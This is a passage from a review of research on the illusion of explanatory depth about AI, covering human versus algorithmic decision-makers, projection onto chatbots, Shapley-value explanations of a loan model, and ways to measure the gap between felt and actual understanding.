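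Fernbach and colleagues proposed that explaining a policy makes people feel they understand it less, which makes them less certain of their position and therefore more moderate. The replications support only the first step. Fernbach and colleagues found a strong correlation of −0.75 between uncertainty and extremity. But they measured both after the explanation, and people with strong views tend to be sure of them anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that uncertainty made anyone more moderate. Someone can discover that she doesn't understand how cap-and-trade works and still oppose it because she distrusts the government or dislikes the party that proposed it.

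Lower felt understanding might still change people's minds in other ways. Meyers and colleagues describe their 2020 experiment, in which participants learned what either economists or the public thought about an economic issue. Participants who had first tried to explain the issue revised their opinions more when the consensus came from economists than when the same consensus came from the public. The same happened after participants tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Trying to explain made people more willing to defer to experts, but that need not make their views more moderate.

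## Why people think they understand judges and doctors better than algorithms

Participants in the earlier experiments mostly rated their understanding of devices, natural phenomena and policies. An AI model often does a job that a person would otherwise do, so people can compare how well they understand each. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) found that people claim to understand the person much better, but that most of this difference disappears after they try to explain how the person decides.

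People demand explanations from algorithms that they don't demand from experts. In 2013, an American named Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent. He received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not find out how the algorithm had arrived at the rating because it was proprietary. Judges also assess how likely defendants are to reoffend, usually without explaining how they reached their conclusions.

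In three surveys described in *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, about 600 people read about a decision by a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist, or by an algorithm doing the same job. They rated from 1 to 7 how much the decision-maker should have to explain the decision. The average rating was higher for the algorithm in all three roles: 5.79 against 5.17 for the judge, 5.66 against 4.73 for the recruiter, and 5.77 against 5.43 for the radiologist.

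Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people ask judges for less explanation than they ask of algorithms because they think they already know how judges decide. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests that people may also accept a judge's unexplained decisions because they take a long and competitive career as a sign that the judge's methods are sound.

### Rating a decision-maker with and without explaining

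Bonezzi and colleagues ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. In Experiment 1A, a judge or a program called COMPAS assessed the risk that a prisoner would reoffend if released on parole. In Experiment 1B, a recruiter or an algorithm evaluated job applicants from recorded video interviews. In Experiment 1C, a radiologist or an algorithm examined MRI scans for osteoarthritis, a joint disease. The texts described the task but not how the decision-maker did it.

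Half of the participants rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7 straight away. The others tried to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding.

| Task | Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
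| Video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Video interviews | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| MRI scans | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| MRI scans | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who had not explained anything rated their understanding of the human between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. After people gave an explanation, the gap was 0.2 points for the judge and 0.3 for the radiologist. It was still 0.8 for the recruiter, perhaps because many participants had been to job interviews and really knew something about how recruiters choose.

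These differences are several times larger than the drops that Meyers and colleagues found. They can't come from people answering the same question twice, because each participant gave only one rating. A general loss of confidence could account for part of the differences, but it doesn't easily explain why ratings fell more than twice as far for the judge as for the algorithm, since failing to explain either should be discouraging.

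A simpler reason for the smaller drop is that people rated their understanding of algorithms lower to begin with. After explaining, every group averaged between 2.6 and 3.8, so the size of each drop depended mostly on the starting rating. This doesn't explain why people start out so much more confident that they understand humans.

Part of the reason may be how people interpret the question, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected for devices. When people are asked whether they understand how a judge assesses a prisoner, they may think of what the judge considers, such as the crime and the prisoner's conduct since, which they can easily name. When they are asked the same question about a computer program, they are more likely to think of its inner workings, which they know they can't describe.

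### Projection

Bonezzi and colleagues propose a different cause. People often infer what others think from their own thoughts, which psychologists call projection. Someone who imagines deciding on parole will quickly think of a way to do it, such as asking whether the prisoner shows remorse and has a family to return to. If she assumes that the judge does much the same, she will feel that she knows how the judge decides. People project more onto those who seem similar to them, so they should project less onto an algorithm than onto a judge.

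Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate their understanding of a device more when its parts are visible. This finding may extend to judges, because although a judge's reasoning is hidden, people may feel that they can see it by looking at their own.

Experiment 2 tested this by changing people's confidence in their own judgement. Half of the 400 participants read that it is rather easy to tell whether a prisoner will reoffend and that ordinary people are pretty good at it. The rest read that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. All participants then rated how well they understood how they themselves would assess the risk. The average rating was 4.53 among those told it was easy and 3.98 among those told it was difficult. Next, participants rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm assesses the risk, tried to explain the process and rated their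 understanding again.

People who read the encouraging message gave the judge an average first rating of 4.64, compared with 3.76 among those who read the discouraging one. First ratings of the algorithm hardly differed, at 3.96 and 3.99. After the explanation, all four groups averaged between 3.0 and 3.3. Ratings of the judge therefore fell much more among people who had read the encouraging message (1.38 points against 0.48), while the drop for the algorithm did not differ significantly between the two messages (0.72 against 0.91).

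Projection predicts this pattern, but the messages also gave people information about the job. A participant told that ordinary people can spot who will reoffend could conclude, without examining her own thinking, that a judge presumably relies on common sense. She would learn nothing from the message about how a program works.

A second result is harder to explain in that way. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated more strongly with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48), and this was also true among people who had read the same message. The weaker correlation is still considerable, which may be because people project onto algorithms to some extent or because some people give high ratings to everything.

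In Experiment 3, Bonezzi and colleagues tried to disrupt projection by making the decision-maker seem less similar to participants. Some of the 400 participants first wrote about how they fundamentally differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. In a separate check with 200 people, this task made radiologists seem less similar to them but did not change how similar algorithms seemed.

| Decision-maker | First task | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining |
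|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | None | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Radiologist | Listing differences | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Algorithm | None | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Algorithm | Listing differences | 3.51 | 2.86 |

After people listed how they differed from the radiologist, they no longer rated their understanding of the radiologist above their understanding of the algorithm. But for most people the most obvious difference is medical training, and writing it down reminds them that they can't read an MRI scan. They might lower their rating for that reason, even if they had never projected their own reasoning onto the radiologist.

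A fourth experiment, reported in the supplement, used a recruiter, whose work requires less specialised training. Participants rated their understanding of the recruiter at 5.61 on average, or 4.58 if they had first listed differences, and their understanding of the algorithm at 4.09. About a third of the gap between recruiter and algorithm remained after participants listed differences. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that projection is only part of the cause. They suggest that people may also think about humans more abstractly than about algorithms, since earlier research found a stronger illusion when people think abstractly.

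### Whether people really know more about humans

None of these experiments tested actual understanding. If participants did know more about judges than about algorithms, at least some of the difference between their ratings would be justified.

In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) asked 130 people to imagine that they needed an infusion, which either pharmacists or AI robots at a hospital would prepare. Participants rated their understanding of the pharmacists at 5.24 out of 7 and of the robots at 4.41. They then answered three multiple-choice questions about the procedure, such as how many times the prescription is checked. Those asked about pharmacists got 1.14 right on average and those asked about robots got 0.95, but the difference was not significant.

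Each of the three questions had three options, so guessing would have given one right answer on average. Both groups apparently knew almost nothing about these details, yet one felt considerably more knowledgeable. Three questions are too few to rule out a small real advantage, and someone could have a fair general idea of what pharmacists do without knowing how often they check a prescription. Still, this result is better evidence of an illusion about humans than a drop in ratings alone would be.

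If people understand experts as little as they understand algorithms, feeling that they understand experts better is a poor reason to demand explanations only for algorithms' decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that this double standard could do harm where an algorithm is opaque but more accurate than the expert it replaces. Young agrees, but adds that clear evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public. Bonezzi and colleagues' results also support removing the double standard the other way, by asking judges and recruiters to explain more.

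### Projection onto chatbots

A chatbot is more like a person than risk-assessment software is, because it converses in ordinary language. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports that people project onto a chatbot almost as much as onto other people. The researchers asked 300 Americans to make choices in economic problems, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then to predict what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. They compared these predictions with the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another 300 people made the same choices and predicted what other participants would do.

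In the problem with 100 tokens, people who gave away one more token predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give 0.35 more and that other people would give 0.55 more. Averaged over nine problems, people projected their own choices onto the chatbot 87% as strongly as onto other people. Projection was not noticeably weaker among those who used AI more often.

He and colleagues measured participants' predictions but not whether they felt they understood the chatbot. If projection does produce that feeling, chatbot users may begin with a larger illusion than the algorithm ratings in Bonezzi and colleagues' research suggest.

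People were also much less accurate about the chatbot than about other participants. They expected it to give away 32 tokens on average, close to their own average gift of 27, but GPT-4o gave 49. The people who predicted other participants' gifts expected an average of 24 tokens, and the true average was 20.

Projection alone could produce this result, without any real knowledge of other people. If each participant predicted that others would give what she gave, the average prediction would equal the average gift, however wrong each participant was about any particular stranger. Projection also probably works less well for predicting a judge or a radiologist, because participants resemble one another more than they resemble someone with that training.

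### How much room an explanation has

People in Experiments 1A to 1C who had not first explained anything rated their understanding of algorithms between 3.2 and 4.2, and of humans between 4.7 and 5.9. If they know equally little about both, their illusion of understanding starts out smaller for AI than for humans. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports the same pattern in medicine.

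The illusion of understanding an algorithm may even be absent at first. When Gong and colleagues asked another 130 people to explain how a pharmacist or a robot would prepare their infusion, ratings of understanding fell from 5.65 to 4.51 for pharmacists but only from 3.30 to 3.27 for robots. People who already say they don't understand something have little reason to lower their rating after trying to explain it.

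In a further experiment with 200 people, Gong and colleagues gave half of the participants an informed-consent form that explained the procedure. Felt understanding of the robots averaged 5.19 among those who read the form and 3.72 among those who did not. For pharmacists, the averages were 5.56 and 5.06, and the difference was not significant. Ratings of pharmacists had less room to rise because they were already higher without the form, but this doesn't fully explain the smaller effect. The form raised ratings of the robots by 45% of the distance to the top of the scale, compared with 26% for pharmacists. People may have felt that the form told them little about pharmacists that they didn't already know.

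This experiment did not test participants' knowledge, so the form may have amplified the illusion or simply taught people how the robots work. Bonezzi and colleagues gave their participants no information about how the decision-makers worked, but they expect the effect of such information to depend on how complex the algorithm is. A short text can explain most of a simple scoring rule, so a reader who then raises her rating of her own understanding from 3 to 5 may be right. The same increase would be harder to justify after an equally short text about a model in which hundreds of features interact.

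## A loan-risk model explained with Shapley values

The lending study by Chromik and colleagues measured both felt and actual understanding, which the consent-form experiment did not. Several researchers had speculated that explanations of AI models might produce the illusion of explanatory depth, but none had tested the idea systematically.

### The model and the shaded table

The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree classifies an applicant through a series of tests on the applicant's data, and the forest's output is the majority result. Although a person can read one tree, a hundred are too many to keep track of. The researchers trained the forest on most of a public set of 614 loan requests, and it classified 83% of the remaining requests correctly.

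The model used only seven features, including credit history, self-employment and number of dependents, to keep the task small. Five of the features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so the model could distinguish at most 384 kinds of applicant. A model that also used exact incomes and loan amounts would distinguish far more.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with its predicted risk of default. In the explained version, colours showed how each feature value affected the prediction. Red meant the value raised the risk above the average of 32%, blue meant it lowered the risk, and a stronger colour meant a larger effect. Pointing at a cell showed the exact figure. Participants could sort the table, draw 16 new requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

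The model's predictions were wrong for half the requests in each table, compared with about 17% of requests outside its training data. This gave participants varied cases, but may have made it harder to tell which patterns were typical.

### How to compute a Shapley value

The colours represented Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP treats an applicant's features as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

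The calculation starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. It then reveals his features one at a time. After each step, it takes the average prediction for everyone who shares the features revealed so far, and credits any change to the newest feature. Since the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

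$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values on the features in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. Seven features have 5,040 orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a shortcut that gives the exact values for models made of decision trees without working through them all.

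Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They are also consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more whatever the other features are, that feature's Shapley value can't fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have both of these properties and a third, technical one.

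The explanation also depends on the comparison case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the comparison case, each gets half of the output. With a different comparison case, a related method called integrated gradients gives the second feature all the credit and the first none, although the model and its prediction are the same.

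### When correct values mislead

Suppose a model's only inputs are whether an applicant is self-employed and whether he lives in the countryside, and all four combinations are equally common. The model predicts a risk of 0.8 if exactly one of the two is true, and 0.2 otherwise. Perhaps farmers and city employees in its data repaid their loans, while city freelancers and village employees often did not.

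The average prediction is 0.5. A self-employed applicant in the city has a predicted risk of 0.8. If the calculation adds his self-employment first, the average stays at 0.5, because half of all self-employed people live in the city (0.8) and half in the countryside (0.2), so self-employment gets no credit. Adding his location then raises the average to 0.8, so location gets +0.3. In the opposite order, location gets nothing and self-employment gets +0.3. Averaged over both orders, each gets +0.15.

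The same calculation gives these values for all four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Predicted risk | Value for employment | Value for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, city | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Employee, countryside | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Self-employed, countryside | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Employee, city | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

A lender who has seen only the first two rows learns that self-employment added 0.15 to one applicant's predicted risk and living in the countryside added 0.15 to another's. For a self-employed applicant from the countryside, the lender adds both figures to the average of 0.5 and expects a risk of 0.8. The figures are correct, but the model predicts 0.2.

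Her method would have worked for a linear model. If the features of such a model are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so it doesn't depend on the other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values suit models whose effects add up but are not very informative about other models. It describes a model in which every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the feature's value. The same thing happens in each row of the table above.

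A careful lender might notice that living in the city and living in the countryside both have a value of +0.15 in the first two rows, so the effect of location must depend on something else. With seven features, this pattern is much harder to spot, because most pairs of applicants differ in several ways at once.

Chromik and colleagues had six of their participants think aloud, and all six realised that features interacted. One realised this on seeing a cell with an unusually strong colour. They often copied an applicant into the simulator and changed one value at a time, which is a good way to find interactions, but they still often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. Some remembered a combination of a few features, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the risk. Others assumed that more dependents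 would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

Lundberg and colleagues propose reporting interactions separately. In the farmer's case, self-employment and location would each get 0 on their own, and the combination would get the whole −0.3. This would have stopped the lender from adding up two separate effects. But with seven features, each applicant would get 28 numbers instead of seven, and much of the coloured table's appeal was that people could take it in quickly.

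*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It applies to methods, including SHAP, whose values add up to the prediction's difference from the average and which treat each feature separately when features don't interact. With any such method, an applicant can get identical values from two models that respond in opposite ways when one of his features changes. Someone who sees only those values therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss at saying whether, for instance, a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's risk.

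The proof assumes features that vary continuously and a family of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. It also concerns the worst case for a person who sees one explanation. The private lenders dealt with a few categories and saw many explanations, so their task was not hopeless. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead, much as the lenders could with the simulator.

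People don't always notice when they go beyond what an explanation contains. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who were shown Shapley values and two other kinds of local explanation for a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When asked about something it did not show, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and answered from that. Access to further explanations did not reliably correct them. In a later online study with 316 people, a chatbot did better by pointing out what the first explanation could not support and then supplying one that answered the question.

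### Ratings and test scores

Chromik and colleagues recruited 40 people for their study through a university mailing list and supervised them by video call. Another 107 people, nearly all with a university degree, took part online without supervision. Most participants in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

The online group began by looking at the model's predictions without explanations for five minutes. Both groups then explored the explained table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model works, took the prediction test and saw their results. They rated their understanding after every stage:

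| Stage | Moderated group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | not included | 4.33 |
| Explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out one's understanding | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The researchers told participants that a 1 meant being able to name the features and what the model predicts, a 4 meant knowing how important the features were relative to one another, and a 7 meant knowing how much each feature value mattered and how the features might interact. The online group's first ratings averaged 4.33, which is high for people who had spent only a few minutes with a table of predictions. On average, they were claiming to know the relative importance of seven features.

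Writing lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, where 48% of participants lowered theirs by at least a point, compared with 25% online. The moderated participants also spent longer writing (10.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 online) and had spent longer exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8). Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects the illusion only if one is willing to make the effort. This is plausible, but the groups also differed in who took part and whether a researcher was watching. People may rate their understanding lower when a researcher has just seen them struggle to put it into words.

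The test had eight questions. In six, participants had to say which of five ranges an applicant's predicted risk fell into, such as 0–20% or 81–100%. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so on average neither group beat guessing by more than one question.

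The number of correct answers somewhat understates how well the participants did, because an answer in the neighbouring range counted as wrong. On average, the moderated group's answers were 1.07 ranges away from the right one and the online group's were 1.22 away, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Many participants probably had a rough idea of who was risky but didn't know how risky they were.

Scores in the online group had a standard deviation of 1.20, almost the same as pure guessing would give. This gives little sign of a minority who had worked out the model, like the one Baer and colleagues found among people with accurate heatmaps. Eight questions are also too few to tell reliably who understood the model better.

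In his dissertation, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik (2021) stresses that the online participants understood less than the moderated ones but rated their understanding higher. The online participants were also more confident in their individual predictions. Again, though, the groups differed in more than effort.

### Why the ratings fell

Taking the test did not significantly lower the ratings in either group. The online participants lowered theirs only after they learned how badly they had done. Their average rating then fell by 0.99 points, and 67% of them gave a lower rating. Rong and colleagues nevertheless summarise the study as showing that people consistently lower their ratings when they have to apply their understanding.

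Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, before anyone told them what was missing. The online lenders wrote an explanation and made eight predictions without noticing much wrong. The final drop in their ratings is still evidence that they had overrated themselves, since they did worse than they expected. But people would probably also lower their ratings after doing badly on a test of capital cities, so the drop is weak evidence that they are especially prone to overrate their knowledge of mechanisms. The moderated group's ratings fell by 0.65 points after writing, which is closer to the original finding.

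The study had no group that gave the same ratings without explaining anything or taking a test. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who only copied a paragraph lowered their ratings by 0.15 to 0.19 points. Repeating the ratings could therefore account for all of the online group's drop of 0.14 after writing, but hardly for the moderated group's drop of 0.65. It also doesn't explain the online group's final drop, because their three previous ratings had barely changed.

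The rating scale is a more serious complication. To place an applicant in the right range, a participant needs to know roughly how the features combine, and only participants who rated themselves a 7 were in effect claiming to know that. Someone who rated herself a 4 could have been right about the relative importance of the features and still have failed most of the questions. When she then lowered her rating, she may have changed her idea of what understanding a model requires, much as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people reinterpret the question about zippers.

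Even if participants clearly overrated their understanding, the explanations may not have been the cause. Nobody took the prediction test after seeing only the model's predictions, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's own predictions.

### Shapley values against no explanation

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults, recruited to be representative of the French population, to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan. A quarter got no explanation, a quarter saw Shapley values for a neural network's decision, and a quarter saw the full points table of a simpler model that adds up points for each feature. The rest saw counterfactual explanations.

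Participants rated three abilities from 1 to 7 and then answered two questions about each, with "I don't know" as an option:

| Ability | Measure | No explanation | Shapley values | Points table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the algorithm | Rating (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.45 | 4.90 |
| | Correct answers (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.36 |
| Changing the application to get the loan | Rating (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.84 |
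| | Correct answers (0–2) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Predicting the result of another application | Rating (1–7) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 5.02 |
| | Correct answers (0–2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

The questions about understanding asked whether the applicant's instalment rate and years of employment had counted for or against him. People who saw the Shapley values answered these much better than people who got no explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding also rose, though not quite significantly (p = 0.07).

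For the other two abilities, ratings rose significantly but test results did not. To predict another application, participants had to say what would happen if, for example, the applicant had more previously approved loans. A Shapley value doesn't show that, because it describes the effect of the number he actually has. The best change to the application was even harder to guess. The applicant would have improved his chances by asking for €3,500 rather than €1,000, and few people would expect a bank to prefer the larger loan.

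On these two abilities, the explanation raised people's felt understanding but left their actual understanding about the same, a pattern that Chromik and colleagues' design could not detect. However, a test with only two questions per ability could miss a small improvement, and the increase in people's confidence that they could predict other applications was only just significant (p = 0.04). John-Mathews's participants also saw only one explanation of one refusal, whereas the private lenders could compare many applicants and try out changes, so the lenders may well have learned more from their explanations.

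People who saw the points table felt more confident than those who saw Shapley values, and they also did much better on both tests where the Shapley values had not helped. The table gave the points for every feature, so people could work out what a different application would score. The comparison is imperfect because the table described a simpler model than the neural network, but John-Mathews found the two models about equally accurate on the credit data.

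## Measuring the gap between felt and actual understanding

The private lenders rated their understanding out of 7 and answered eight questions. Researchers have no agreed way to compare the two scores to measure how far the lenders overrated themselves. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of experiments with users, Ma (2024) notes that researchers evaluate explanations by different methods even when the explanations serve similar goals.

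### Four measures of calibration

The original experiments used the fall in self-rating, $R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}}$, after a person explains something or takes a test. This measure doesn't require a test score, but it detects only the ignorance that people notice, and it depends on how well they expected to do. When Chromik and colleagues showed the lenders their results, supervised participants with four correct predictions out of eight did not lower their ratings on average, while online participants with five did. By this measure, the online participants had the larger illusion, although they scored higher.

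People's standards can also shift between the two ratings. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations of an AI system, yet said it had improved. Seeing how much there was to know had changed what they counted as good understanding. In *Information That Matters* (2024), six participants lowered their ratings after getting answers to their questions about a system, while four raised them. One of the six had been convinced at first but now felt that "there's something missing". A drop like this looks like a corrected illusion, but the person may also have learned something.

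A more direct measure puts the rating and the test score on the same range and subtracts:

$$G=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}-\frac{S-g}{N-g}$$

Here *R* is the rating, *S* is the number of correct answers out of *N*, and *g* is the number expected from guessing. A positive *G* means the person overrates her understanding. The formula treats the middle of the rating scale as equivalent to half marks on the test, which is rarely justified.

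Researchers can also calculate the correlation between ratings and scores across people:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. The correlation shows whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, whatever units the two scales use. But it ignores the overall level of the ratings, just as a comparison of averages ignores who gave which rating. Suppose four people rate themselves and take a test, both out of 100:

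| Person | Felt understanding | Actual understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| C | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| D | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The group is perfectly calibrated on average, but the correlation between ratings and scores is zero, so nobody could use the ratings to pick out the people who understand the model. Conversely, if each person's rating were exactly 30 points above their score, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone overrated their understanding.

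*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) found that, among 147 people who had to apply a rule for fair decisions, those who scored higher tended to be more confident that they understood the rule. The study takes this as a sign that participants judged their ability accurately, but the correlation shows only that ranking them by confidence would roughly match ranking them by score.

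Finally, people can state how confident they are in each prediction. If $c_i$ is the probability that a person gives to her *i*th prediction being right, and $x_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, her overconfidence over *n* predictions is

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-x_i)$$

Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten predictions and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This measure has the advantage of putting confidence and accuracy on the same scale, but it requires people to state probabilities. Chromik and colleagues collected confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident", which can't be converted to percentages because nobody knows what percentage "confident" stands for. The measure also covers only confidence in individual answers. A person may know that her hunches about a model are right 60% of the time and still be wrong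 about why they work.

### The online lenders' gap

Just after the prediction test, before seeing their results, the online lenders rated their understanding at an average of 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is (4.63 − 1) / 6, or 0.61 of the range. They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, or 0.33. Guessing would have given 1.86 correct answers, so the score corrected for guessing is (2.66 − 1.86) / (8 − 1.86), or 0.13. The gap between felt and actual understanding is a little under 0.3 without the correction and a little under 0.5 with it.

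These figures are only illustrative, because the two scales have no common zero. A rating of 1 still meant some knowledge of the model, whereas a corrected score of 0 means doing no better than chance. The midpoints don't match either, since someone with the knowledge that a 4 stands for would not necessarily score exactly half.

Scoring the same answers by average error also changes the gap between felt and actual understanding, from almost 0.5 to about 0.3. The online lenders were off by an average of 1.22 ranges, compared with 1.7 for guessing, which puts them 28% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

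Comparisons between groups are safer. At the same stage, the supervised lenders gave lower ratings (4.10) than the online lenders and scored slightly higher (2.85). The online lenders therefore had the larger gap between ratings and scores, regardless of how the two scales are aligned.

### How luck can look like poor self-knowledge

Test scores are partly luck, which can make accurate self-ratings look wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each have an even chance of predicting a model correctly on any question, and all of them know this and rate themselves at 50%. On an eight-question test, about 360 of them will get three or fewer right, averaging 31%. If a researcher examines these low scorers separately, they will appear to overrate themselves by 19 points. About 360 others will get five or more right and appear to underrate themselves by the same amount.

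Sorting people by their test scores and then comparing their self-ratings with those same scores can make low scorers look more overconfident than they are, because some of them scored low through bad luck. This is regression to the mean, which also accounts for part of the Dunning-Kruger effect. One remedy is to sort people by their answers to half of the questions and compare their ratings with their scores on the other half, since bad luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second.

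The online lenders' scores varied about as much as they would have if the lenders had been guessing. Grouping them into good and poor predictors would therefore mostly have reflected luck, and the poor predictors would have seemed especially deluded. Even people who work with statistics can easily make such mistakes. Shiffrin and colleagues chose linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data, as their main example of something scientists believe they understand better than they do.

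Luck also weakens correlations, approximately according to the formula

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_R\,\rho_S}$$

where $\rho_R$ and $\rho_S$ are the reliabilities of the ratings and the test scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences between people. If only a quarter of the variation in test scores is real, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3 even with perfectly reliable ratings.

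This complicates a finding by Baer and colleagues. In their experiment with curves, ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only among people who saw fully accurate heatmaps. People in the groups whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct differed so little in their ability to predict that even excellent self-knowledge would hardly have produced a correlation. Nobody in these groups correctly predicted more than 75% of the classifications, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, close to the 0.11 expected for the share of heads in 20 coin tosses. The missing correlation therefore doesn't show that faulty heatmaps made people worse at judging their own understanding.

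With accurate heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance (standard deviation 0.24), so few scored near the group's average of 69%. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the lack of correlation in the 85% group, where scores still varied considerably (standard deviation 0.18).

### How the choice of test changes the gap

In the loan study, participants had to estimate the risk of six applicants. The model predicted a risk of 0% or 100% for two of them, and a participant who knew only which features were bad signs had a fair chance of estimating these two correctly. The other four were at 11%, 29%, 68% and 69%, so participants also had to know how strongly the good and bad signs offset each other. The same participants would probably have looked better calibrated on a test with only extreme applicants, and worse on one with only borderline applicants.

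When people can do the model's job themselves, their score on a prediction test also depends on how many of the model's mistakes the test contains. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked people to predict how a program would classify sentences from restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for the words, and it got half of the 20 test sentences wrong. For example, it classified "Wouldn't recommend" as positive because it did not handle contractions properly. Someone who ignored the program and classified every sentence by her own reading would have got ten right, the score expected from guessing. If the test had contained only sentences that the program got right, she would have scored 100% and seemed to understand the program perfectly.

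Testing people's understanding of one output can also give a different result from testing their understanding of the whole model. In John-Mathews's experiment with refused loans, Shapley values helped people identify what had counted for or against the applicant but not predict what would happen to other applications. If the test had included only questions about the individual refusal, the results would have suggested that people's understanding had improved along with their confidence.

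Similarly, people who can predict a model's outputs can't necessarily find its errors. *Why not both?* (2023) used nine multiple-choice questions on five aspects of understanding. People who had seen explanations were better at simulating the model than people who had seen only its predictions, but no better at detecting its wrong predictions. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which people's performance on forward simulation did not differ between explanations, but their performance on changing an input to change the output did.

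*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding because people may guess an answer or recognise one they could not have produced. Correcting for guessing solves only the first problem. The study combines factual questions, predictions and free-text explanations, and reports that there are no shared guidelines for designing such tests.

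### A formula for amplification

Amplification concerns the change that an explanation causes, so the formula compares a group that saw explanations (*E*) with one that did not (0):

$$A=\frac{F_E-F_0}{s_F}-\frac{U_E-U_0}{s_U}$$

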